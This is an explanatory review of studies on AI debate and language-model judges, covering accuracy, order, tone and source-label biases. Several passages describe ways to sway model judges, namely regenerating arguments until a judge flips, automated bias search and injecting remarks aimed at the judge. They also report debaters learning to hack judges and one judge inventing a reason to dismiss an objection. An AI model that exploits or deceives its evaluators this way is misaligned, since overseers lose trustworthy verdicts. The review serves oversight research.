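Programs and puzzles have answers that a computer can check, but people more often argue about claims such as whether a cloth mask works as well as a surgical one. Experts have evidence on such claims, yet much of the public has already taken a side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against journal articles. The human judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. They were right 63.2% of the time before a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and 70.1% afterwards. With a single adviser instead of a debate, their accuracy was almost unchanged, at 60.0%.

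An adviser easily moved people in both directions, which the average doesn't show. Among people who started with the wrong answer and had an adviser arguing for the right one, 75% ended up right. Among those who started with the right answer and had an adviser arguing against it, only 49% kept it. For people with mainstream views, a correct answer turned into an incorrect one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

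As a judge, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it took on the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and the debaters knew this profile. It isn't obvious why playing a person should make a judge more accurate, and a newer study using similar instructions did not find judges that outperformed people.

That study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half of them held a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, and their low starting accuracy left a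 lot of room for improvement. A comparison group with a single adviser started at 51% and did not improve.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. The debates helped the models less than they helped people, but the models' verdicts were still far more accurate because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. The declared winner can therefore be right nine times in ten even though the debate contributed almost nothing. Someone who wants to know which of two factual claims is true might do just as well by asking the model directly.

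The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under this instruction fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%, so neither came close to recovering. However, the prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so they may have been following the first instruction more than resisting the debate's arguments.

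Letting the judges confer did not reliably fix such mistakes. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while judges in a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, which were also assigned different personas, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, and those in a mistaken minority switched to it 27.8% of the time. Discussion can therefore lead copies of one model to agree on a wrong answer.

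### Questions with no agreed answer

Accuracy means little when a question has no agreed answer, but we can still ask whether a judge recognises this. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 two-sided questions from ten datasets. They cover seven kinds of disagreement:

- moral dilemmas
- who or what caused an outcome
- ambiguous inferences from a short text
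- unsolved scientific questions, such as whether parallel universes exist
- matters of taste
- controversial public questions
- cultural and social norms

In datasets where many people had answered each question, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

The table shows how often five models were neutral on 100 questions from the site ProCon, such as whether the United States should protect undocumented immigrants who arrived as children. Each model took three roles. As an answerer, it said whether it agreed, disagreed or found the question debatable. As a judge, it read two short responses, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and either compared them or scored them. The judge that gave scores is called pointwise, and it counts as neutral when both sides get the same score. In the debates, two copies of the model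 argued for three rounds, and a third copy named a winner or declared a tie.

| Model | Answering directly | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | under 1% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | under 1% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

Every model that almost always called these questions debatable still picked a side on most of them as a pairwise judge, even though the prompt allowed a tie. The same happened with matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions, but the pattern was weaker elsewhere. On ambiguous inferences, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral only 17% of the time when it answered directly, but it scored both sides equally 82% of the time.

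Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality is partly a facade, which goes a little too far because the models were asked different questions in different roles. The judge's prompt asked which response was better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. A judge can find an issue debatable and still think, without contradiction, that one side wrote the better response, just as a debate judge can award the round to a side they disagree with. However, a user who reads "Pro wins" may mistake it for the model's answer to the underlying question.

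Some of the judges' explanations suggest that they were deciding the issue itself. The judges tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, and they recommended vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds. Where human answers were available, the pairwise judges' verdicts were further from the spread of human opinion than the pointwise judges' verdicts.

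Even when the model answered directly, the options in the prompt strongly affected how often it stayed neutral. On questions with conflicting evidence on the web, GPT-4o gave a neutral answer 85% of the time when "debatable" was one of the options, but only 31% of the time when it could answer freely. Someone who asks "who is right, A or B?" doesn't offer a neutral option and will usually get A or B as the answer.

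### The judge's own opinion

If a model already favours one answer, the debate may have little effect on its verdict. A year before *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, some of the same researchers looked at this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

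When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different pairs of debaters who argued both sides. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the more common answer. Coin tosses would have given about 58%, because 24 tosses rarely split evenly. When a single adviser argued for one side or the other, the figure was 77.7%, so the judge must often have rejected the only case it had heard.

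Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior opinion substantially influenced its verdicts. This is plausible, but they did not ask the judge for its opinion before the debates. The same numbers could also arise if one side had the better case in some dilemmas, so that any reasonable judge would keep choosing it. Measuring the effect of prior opinion requires asking the judge first and then checking how often a debate changes its answer.

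*Arbiters of Ambivalence* similarly leaves open whether judges keep their initial stance. Radharapu and colleagues concluded that they do because each judge's share of ties stayed much the same when the debating models changed. But a judge could declare just as many ties while giving the wins to different sides.

All four models also won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model without knowing that model's views, it found the arguments against those views clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments. That would not explain why the models won less often with these arguments. They may have done so because Claude 3.5 Haiku shared many of their opinions and favoured arguments for conclusions it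 already accepted.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having them debate each other. Their proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A false claim has to conflict with the evidence somewhere, and a capable opponent can point out the conflict. The judge then has to check only that one point, which is much easier than settling the whole question. If this is right, the side telling the truth should usually win.

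The argument assumes that the opponent can find the flaw. Elasky and colleagues' results support this assumption for strong critics, but a critic no better than the judge added nothing. When two people argue, the one who is right may not know why the other is wrong.

It also assumes that the judge can check the flaw and will do so. Judges could check using verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and using the counterexample in the tree problem. But gpt-oss-20B dismissed a correct objection for a reason it had made up. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long or complicated that nobody can find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and the tests with short transcripts and simple claims hardly address it.

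A third assumption is that the judge will give up a mistaken belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, people did this more often than models, but people are not always good at it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people GPT-4's answers to hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and had them research the answers online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the incorrect ones.

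In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of hard questions correctly. People who discussed the questions with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Many experiments that favour debate compare it with an adviser who is wrong half the time. This fairly tests whether a judge can resist a bad adviser, but a real model is often right far more than half the time, which makes it harder for debate to do better than simply believing the model.

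Truth's advantage may not last once debaters learn what works on a particular judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a critic protected the judge throughout training in its mathematics experiments, which gives some reason for optimism. The paper also warns that, without constraints, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. People who often argue in front of the same chatbot could similarly learn its weaknesses.

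The correct side has an advantage when the dispute depends on something the judge can check and a capable debater points it out. Many online arguments meet neither condition. The model's verdict may still be right when the facts are well known, but mostly because those facts were already in its training data.

### When "undecided" is the right verdict

When the question is who argued better, "undecided" means that the two sides were about equally good, but when the question is who is right, it means that the available evidence doesn't settle the matter, even if one side argued much better. In the Mill Road example, B had the stronger arguments from the start, but until the county published its comparison, nobody could tell from the thread whether the speed limit had worked. Before then, the correct verdict was a win for B on argument and "undecided" on the facts.

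Questions of value need different treatment from questions of fact. If the evidence is good enough, a model can judge which policy would prevent more injuries, but whether preventing them is worth slower journeys depends on how much people care about each. The model can give a verdict if the parties have agreed on a standard for weighing the two. Otherwise, it should identify which part of the dispute is factual and leave the rest undecided.

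Disagreement alone is not a good reason to abstain. Many people disputed the COVID-19 claims, yet the journal evidence was clear enough to mark them true or false. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions lack a settled answer. One question they treated as unsettled was whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. A model that calls every contested claim debatable would avoid some errors, but it would treat well-supported and baseless claims alike.

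A judge may also have a view but too little confidence to act on it. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and abstaining is worth 0. If the judge has a probability $p$ of being right, giving a verdict is worthwhile only when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the judge should abstain unless it is more than 75% likely to be right. A threshold like this worked well with the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment. It works less well with an overconfident model, which will report 95% confidence in verdicts that are wrong far more than 5% of the time. A user would first have to test the model on similar cases with known answers to find out how often it is right at a given level of reported confidence.

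A tie can also be uninformative. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the responses on the ProCon questions with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both sides the same score 95% of the time, usually the lowest possible, because there was little to judge. To be useful, an "undecided" verdict therefore needs a reason, such as missing evidence, a conflict of values or two equally good cases, since the parties can go and look for missing evidence but not for a solution to the other two.

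## What in the wording and order of a debate moves the verdict?

A judge of the arguments should mostly give the same verdict when a debater makes the same case at twice the length, in angrier words, or last instead of first. Early model judges often changed their verdicts. The newest ones hardly react to order when they compare two short answers, but they still react to tone. In longer disputes, order still changed many verdicts, though that evidence comes from slightly older models.

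### Order and labels in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 name the winners of 1,500 debates from debate.org, all of which one side had won by more than two votes. GPT-4 agreed with the site's voters on up to 86.2% of debates and GPT-3.5 on up to 82.0%, depending on how the prompt labelled the two sides. Two of the researchers judged 75 of the debates and agreed with the voters on 77% and 79% of them, compared with 84% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much worse in Rescala and colleagues' test, which also included close votes and allowed ties.

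They then looked for biases in a balanced sample of 1,300 debates, in which Pro and Con won equally often and each spoke last equally often. The prompt told the model to answer with one of the two sides' labels, and both models leaned towards the label the prompt mentioned second. This bias comes from the wording of the question, not from who spoke first. When the sides were labelled A and B, mentioning Con's label second in every debate, rather than in a random half, moved 54 of GPT-4's verdicts to Con and 6 to Pro.

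The labels could have a larger effect. Both models tended to pick the side labelled B over A, and −1 over 1. When the researchers swapped 1 and −1 between the sides, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in about 45% of debates and GPT-4 in about 14%. GPT-3.5 showed little bias between M and N, neighbouring letters that people rarely use to rank things, so they are safer labels than A and B. GPT-3.5 also did worse when asked for the loser instead of the winner, agreeing with the voters only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, while GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time.

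Both models favoured whoever spoke last. GPT-3.5 picked Pro in 61% of the debates that Pro ended and in 33% of those that Con ended. The figures for GPT-4 were 55% and 45%. The voters in this sample had not favoured the last speaker, so the preference came from the models. Across all the site's debates, however, a rule that the last speaker always wins matched the voters 67.5% of the time. People may also be swayed by the last word, or speaking last may be a real advantage because the opponent can't reply. Con usually spoke last on the site, so last speakers may also have won more often because Con had the easier side.

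*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* likewise found that the second debater has an advantage when models take turns. Researchers can avoid this by having both sides write each round at the same time, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did. That study also presented every debate to the judges in both orders.

### Order effects in newer models

A model that changes its verdict when the sides swap places might have changed it anyway on a second run. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this with a measure they call the excess:

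$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets an identical prompt again, and RR is the share that stay the same when two answers to the same question are swapped. The swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for five models of 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). For the two judges from 2024, it changed 37 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 with GPT-4o.

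The same study tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing anything. All eight had a position effect, of up to 24 verdicts in 100, although every prompt told them to ignore the order. Five of the eight are ordinary language models retrained for the purpose. A service that switches to one of these to save money may therefore reintroduce a position effect that has nearly disappeared in the best chatbots.

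Models of a similar age can also differ greatly in how much order affects their verdicts. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting answers on 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and it chose whichever came first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting answers on only 142 comparisons, with a much weaker lean towards the second summary.

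Short answers and summaries are much easier to compare than the two sides of a dispute. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Models wrote arguments for each party, and 20 set-ups of other models, or of the same models with more or less reasoning, decided the cases. In part of the experiment, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments:

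| Judge | Verdicts that changed | First party won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 18% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 23% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% |

Most of the 20 set-ups did not significantly favour either position, but all of them changed some verdicts when the order was reversed. In nearly every set-up, reversing the order caused more change than repeating a case without arguments. These trials paired arguments by GPT-5.1 with those of the much less persuasive GPT-4o. The order would probably decide more cases between equally skilled opponents, because more of those cases would be close.

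### Swapping the order

To find a position effect, run the same case twice with the sides in opposite orders. This is a form of counterbalancing, and it gives four possible results. In an invented example, a model judges 100 debates both ways:

| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 |
| B | B | 30 |
| A | B | 6 |
| B | A | 24 |

In 70 debates the order made no difference. In 6 the model chose whichever side came first, and in 24 whichever came second, so the verdict depended on the order in 30 debates. Over all 200 runs, the side in second place won 118 times, or 59%, which looks like a mild lean. If the 30 had split evenly, each position would have won exactly half the time, and a check for an overall lean would have found nothing. GPT-5 nano showed almost no lean in the legal cases, but over half its verdicts changed when the order did.

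Some of the 30 changes may be due to chance. If repeating the prompt in the same order changes 10 verdicts in 100, then CR is 0.90, RR is 0.70, and the excess is 0.20. The order therefore accounts for roughly 20 of the changes, and the other 10 would probably have happened anyway.

Opening statements and rounds that both sides wrote at the same time are easy to swap. A forum thread is harder to reorder because a reply makes no sense before the post it answers. The user can leave the thread in order and swap the labels, or swap which side the question mentions first, but neither change removes the advantage of having the last word. It may help to ask the judge whether the last post made new points, since the other side had no chance to answer them.

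When a model gives different verdicts in the two orders, a common rule is to call a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this rule on 400 comparisons of chatbot answers. The rule raised Gemini Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points, but the gains for other models were too small to be significant. On a second test, made of deliberately misleading but clear-cut cases, the rule lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, because the models had often picked the right answer in one of the two orders and the rule replaced it with a tie.

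An alternative is to average the two runs. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being the better side when A comes first and 40% when B does. The average of 65% makes A a weak favourite, where the other rule would declare a tie. Each side has been in each position once, so a constant advantage for one position largely cancels out. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with the decision models, and accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Chatbots don't usually report a reliable probability, but a user can run each order five times and count the verdicts. If A wins all five runs when it comes first and two of five when it comes second, it has won seven out of ten. If each side wins only when it comes first, the verdicts can't be used to pick a winner.

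Irrelevant changes mostly affect close calls. Across most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given less than 60% probability, but only 3% of those above 90%. So when two runs conflict, someone trying to settle a quarrel has good reason to report that the sides were close.

### Length, tone and skill

The newest model judges penalise padding, though many people still assume that chatbots favour longer arguments, as Khan and colleagues' model judges did in 2024. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five judges from 2026 became more likely to reject it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The older test that they built on had padded only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding would reach the right verdict and look unbiased.

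Emotional language affects the 2026 judges as strongly as it did the older ones. Another model rewrote some of the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. A typical decision model picked the better answer 99% of the time before the rewriting, but 42% of the time when the better answer was the one rewritten to be emotional. Averaged over the tests of padding and tone, accuracy fell from 94% to 77% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 97% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

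These judges may not have been wrong. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, which an emotional rewrite can easily spoil. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which is what we'd expect if some had damaged the answer and others hadn't. The citation results have a similar problem. The 2026 judges often rejected a better answer once it included an invented reference, but some of the references were implausible, and a careful human reader might have done the same.

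A skilled advocate changes more than one feature of an argument at a time. Four models wrote arguments for both parties in Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, so no advocate had the better side more often than the others. The more persuasive advocate still won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

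The stronger advocates might have found better points, or they might have presented the same points better. To test which, Suttle and Lillis gave all the advocates a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. This made the judges slightly less sensitive to the choice of advocate in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but no difference was statistically significant. Knowing the best available points therefore explains only a little of the advantage. The rest must come from how the advocates choose, develop and phrase their points. Part of that is good legal reasoning, which ought to affect a verdict, so not all of the advantage is bias.

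### Sixty-eight detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, changed one feature of the debates at a time and tested both people and models as judges. The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The two sides alternated for six turns in total, describing the scene, arguing and rebutting. The judges saw the debate but not the story.

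Each story had one ordinary debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways and left the opponent's turns as they were:

- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the speaker relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent's claim.
- Jargon: the speaker describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
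- Length: the speaker goes on for longer and adds a second supporting reason.

The researchers applied each method to each side and wrote two versions each time, so 64 of the 68 debates were manipulated. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the side that accused the real culprit.

People chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side was manipulated and 49.7% of the time when the other side was. On average, the manipulations shifted choices towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, half the gap between those two figures (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped the side accusing the innocent suspect as well as the side accusing the culprit, so they could push people away from the truth.

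| Manipulation | Shift in people's verdicts | 95% interval | Model verdicts moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 26 |
| Fallacies | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 23 |
| Jargon | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 23 |
| Length | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 25 |

No single manipulation had a significant effect, because only about 75 people saw each one. We can't tell from this experiment whether jargon works better than length, or whether either works alone. Length had the largest estimated effect, but the added length included a second reason, which judges may have been right to give some weight.

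The 72 people who read an ordinary debate chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker used one of the tricks. So only the second speakers seem to have gained from the tricks. This may be chance, since the group of 72 is small, but it makes the pooled result less solid.

Six models also judged every debate. In each story, each model already favoured one side of the ordinary debate, so only the 32 of 64 debates that manipulated the other side could win it over.

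| Model | Verdicts moved, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 |

These counts can't show how often such tricks move models in general. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of the six models towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise generated it again. Every debate in the set had therefore moved a model, however many failed attempts came before it. The results also record only one verdict per model for each debate, so some of the moves may be ordinary variation between runs, which this selection would keep. The comparison between models is more informative, since the same 64 debates moved GPT-5.4 often and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly at all.

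People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the ordinary debates, at 75% against 32%. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues treat this as an advantage for the first speaker, but they never swapped the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit always went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may instead come from the second pair being harder. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second.

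The models instead favored the second speaker on the same ordinary debates, in 15 of 24 verdicts. This matches the tendency of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose the last speaker, but four stories are too few to establish that people and models differ. A fair comparison would give people and models every story in both orders.

Recognising a trick may offer some protection. The 30% of people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to find fault with a side they have already rejected.

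### Writing for the judge

Debaters who know that a model will judge them can write to suit it. With the 2026 judges, the obvious advice is to write calmly, cut padding and leave out doubtful references. This would improve most forum posts, so encouraging it does some good. But the advice can go out of date, since padding helped with GPT-3.5 Turbo and hurts now. Writing for the judge also gives an advantage to someone who has studied it over an opponent who is thinking only about the topic.

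A more determined participant can try different versions to find what works. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues did this by regenerating debates until a model changed its verdict. A debater with a chatbot could ask for ten versions of a post, have the likely judge assess each against the opponent's last reply, and post the one that wins most often. This kind of selection made the judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but both debaters used it and a program checked their quotations. In an ordinary argument, perhaps only one side would do this, and probably nobody would check the quotations.

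*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases in judges. One model rewrites wrong answers to include features that judges are known to favor, and the judge compares them with the right answers. When the judge picks a wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on its reasoning. The first model checks these explanations for signs of new biases, such as overvaluing novelty. It tests each suspected bias on new questions, adds the bias to its list if it increases the judge's errors, and repeats the process with the longer list.

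Across seven small models, adding the discovered features to wrong answers raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. The researchers also used the method to build a harder test, on which four of five stronger models did no better than guessing. The questions had known answers that the judge could in principle have worked out. On a question of policy or manners, it would have less to check an answer against.

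Training can produce the same result without anyone intending it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained against a weaker model judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Researchers call this judge hacking, and some have proposed panels of different judges as a defence. The detective debates give this some support, because a trick that changed one model's verdict often had no effect on other models. But Lukassen and colleagues found that the decision models and the 2026 chatbots tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so even a varied panel may share more weaknesses than one would expect. Hiding the judge's identity from the participants may help more, because they then can't rehearse against that model.

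A participant can also address the judge directly, with text meant to influence its verdict. The model receives its instructions and the transcript together as text, so it may treat a remark in the transcript as part of its instructions. The person running the judge should clearly mark where the transcript begins and ends, and tell the model that everything inside is material to assess. An instruction alone is weak protection, as the decision models' failure to ignore order shows, so it's also worth removing such remarks before asking for a verdict.

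## Does the verdict change when the model is told who wrote the argument?

An author label often changes a model's verdict on the same text. In the newest models the average change is usually small, but individual changes vary so much from text to text that the average is a poor guide to any one dispute. Some of the largest recent changes came when the label clashed with the argument, such as a national security argument attributed to an antiwar group.

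The basic experiment has two forms. With a pointwise judge, researchers ask for a score without a label and then, in a fresh prompt, with one. The effect of label $c$ is the difference between the average scores:

$$\text{Bias}_c = \bar{x}_c - \bar{x}_{\text{blind}}$$

To test a pairwise judge, researchers label each text, then swap the labels while keeping the texts in the same order. Suppose the first text wins 60 of 100 comparisons when it is labelled "expert" and the second "unknown", but 45 when the labels are swapped. The swap has shifted the result by 15 points. As with swapped orders, this is a net figure, so more than 15 verdicts may have changed.

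### The Zurich study

The best-known experiment of this kind is Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), from the University of Zurich. It used four models that newer ones have since replaced: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short paragraphs on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four then rated each of the 4,800 paragraphs from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the paragraph to "a person", to a person from the United States, France or China, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

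Without a label, the average rating was above 90% whichever models wrote and rated the paragraphs. The main exception was Taiwan, where DeepSeek gave Grok 2's paragraphs an average of only 56%. Germani and Spitale see the high ratings as evidence that the models don't have sharply opposed ideologies. But they had asked each model for the right position to hold, and the models tended to write nuanced paragraphs that are easy to agree with. One-sided arguments might have divided the models more.

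All four models gave lower ratings when the prompt attributed the paragraphs to "a person from China". DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, reacted most, with a drop of 6.2 percentage points across all topics. The drops were larger on the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza):

| Model | Change under "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
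| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek rated one paragraph in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The same thing happened with other nationalities. Grok 2 rated a paragraph in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the position didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral gave slightly higher ratings under the Chinese label and slightly lower ones under the American label. On environmental topics, the Chinese label had no visible effect.

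Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that the models are simply hostile to Chinese people. They suggest that a model treats people as sharing their government's position and rates the text from that point of view. This explanation fits the examples well, but the experiment didn't separate it from others, such as training that rewards caution on sensitive subjects.

The models had to rate how much they agreed with the text, and the prompt didn't mention the quality of the argument. The results therefore show that a label can change whether a model agrees with a position, but not whether it changes who the model judges to have argued better.

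### When the source doesn't fit the argument

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, that did ask about the strength of arguments. It used six short texts, two on opposite sides of each of three issues: American AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on public debt, and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Loi presented each text under the names of different parties and advocacy groups and collected 2,976 ratings, mostly from five chat models. GPT-6 Sol gave these average scores, out of 1, to the two American texts:

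| Argument | From CODEPINK, an antiwar group | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If Sol simply marked CODEPINK down, the gap between the columns would be about the same in both rows. If one text were just better than the other, both columns would change by the same amount. To find what neither explanation covers, Loi subtracted one gap from the other, which gives a quantity called the interaction:

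$$(0.359 - 0.639) - (0.742 - 0.721) = -0.301$$

The effect of the name therefore depended on the argument it was attached to. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol had interactions larger than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five chat models, stayed below 0.05 throughout, so newer models aren't necessarily less sensitive to labels. The study had no condition without a label, so we can't tell whether CODEPINK's name lowered the national security score or the College Republicans' name raised it.

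The obvious explanation, a poor fit between source and argument, doesn't account for every difference. Sonnet 4.5 treated the AfD and the Junge Liberale differently on the debt limit, although Loi had chosen them as sources on the same side. In earlier exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes counted a poor fit against an argument and sometimes in its favour. It lowered its score for keeping the debt limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the author was Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, it raised its score for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the author was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind suggested that the economic reasons were strong. Those ratings followed one another in the same conversation, however, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

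### Expert, human, model, unknown

Many labels don't imply any political position. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all of them, but the prompt attributed each text to a human author, a human expert in the field, a language model or an unknown source. The table gives the shift, in percentage points, towards the first label in each row when the labels were swapped.

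| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The researchers infer that arguments do best when attributed to an expert, followed by a human, a model and an unknown author. All the shifts point the same way, which supports the lower part of this order, but a shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts in 100, so individual small shifts could be chance. The top of the order is less certain because the expert and human labels were never compared directly. The claim that the expert label does better rests on comparing 18 with 7 for one model on one set of texts.

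Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six models, all of them now old, and to the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The results for the short stories vary widely:

| Judge | Human over model | Educated over uneducated | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 19 | 3% |
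| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
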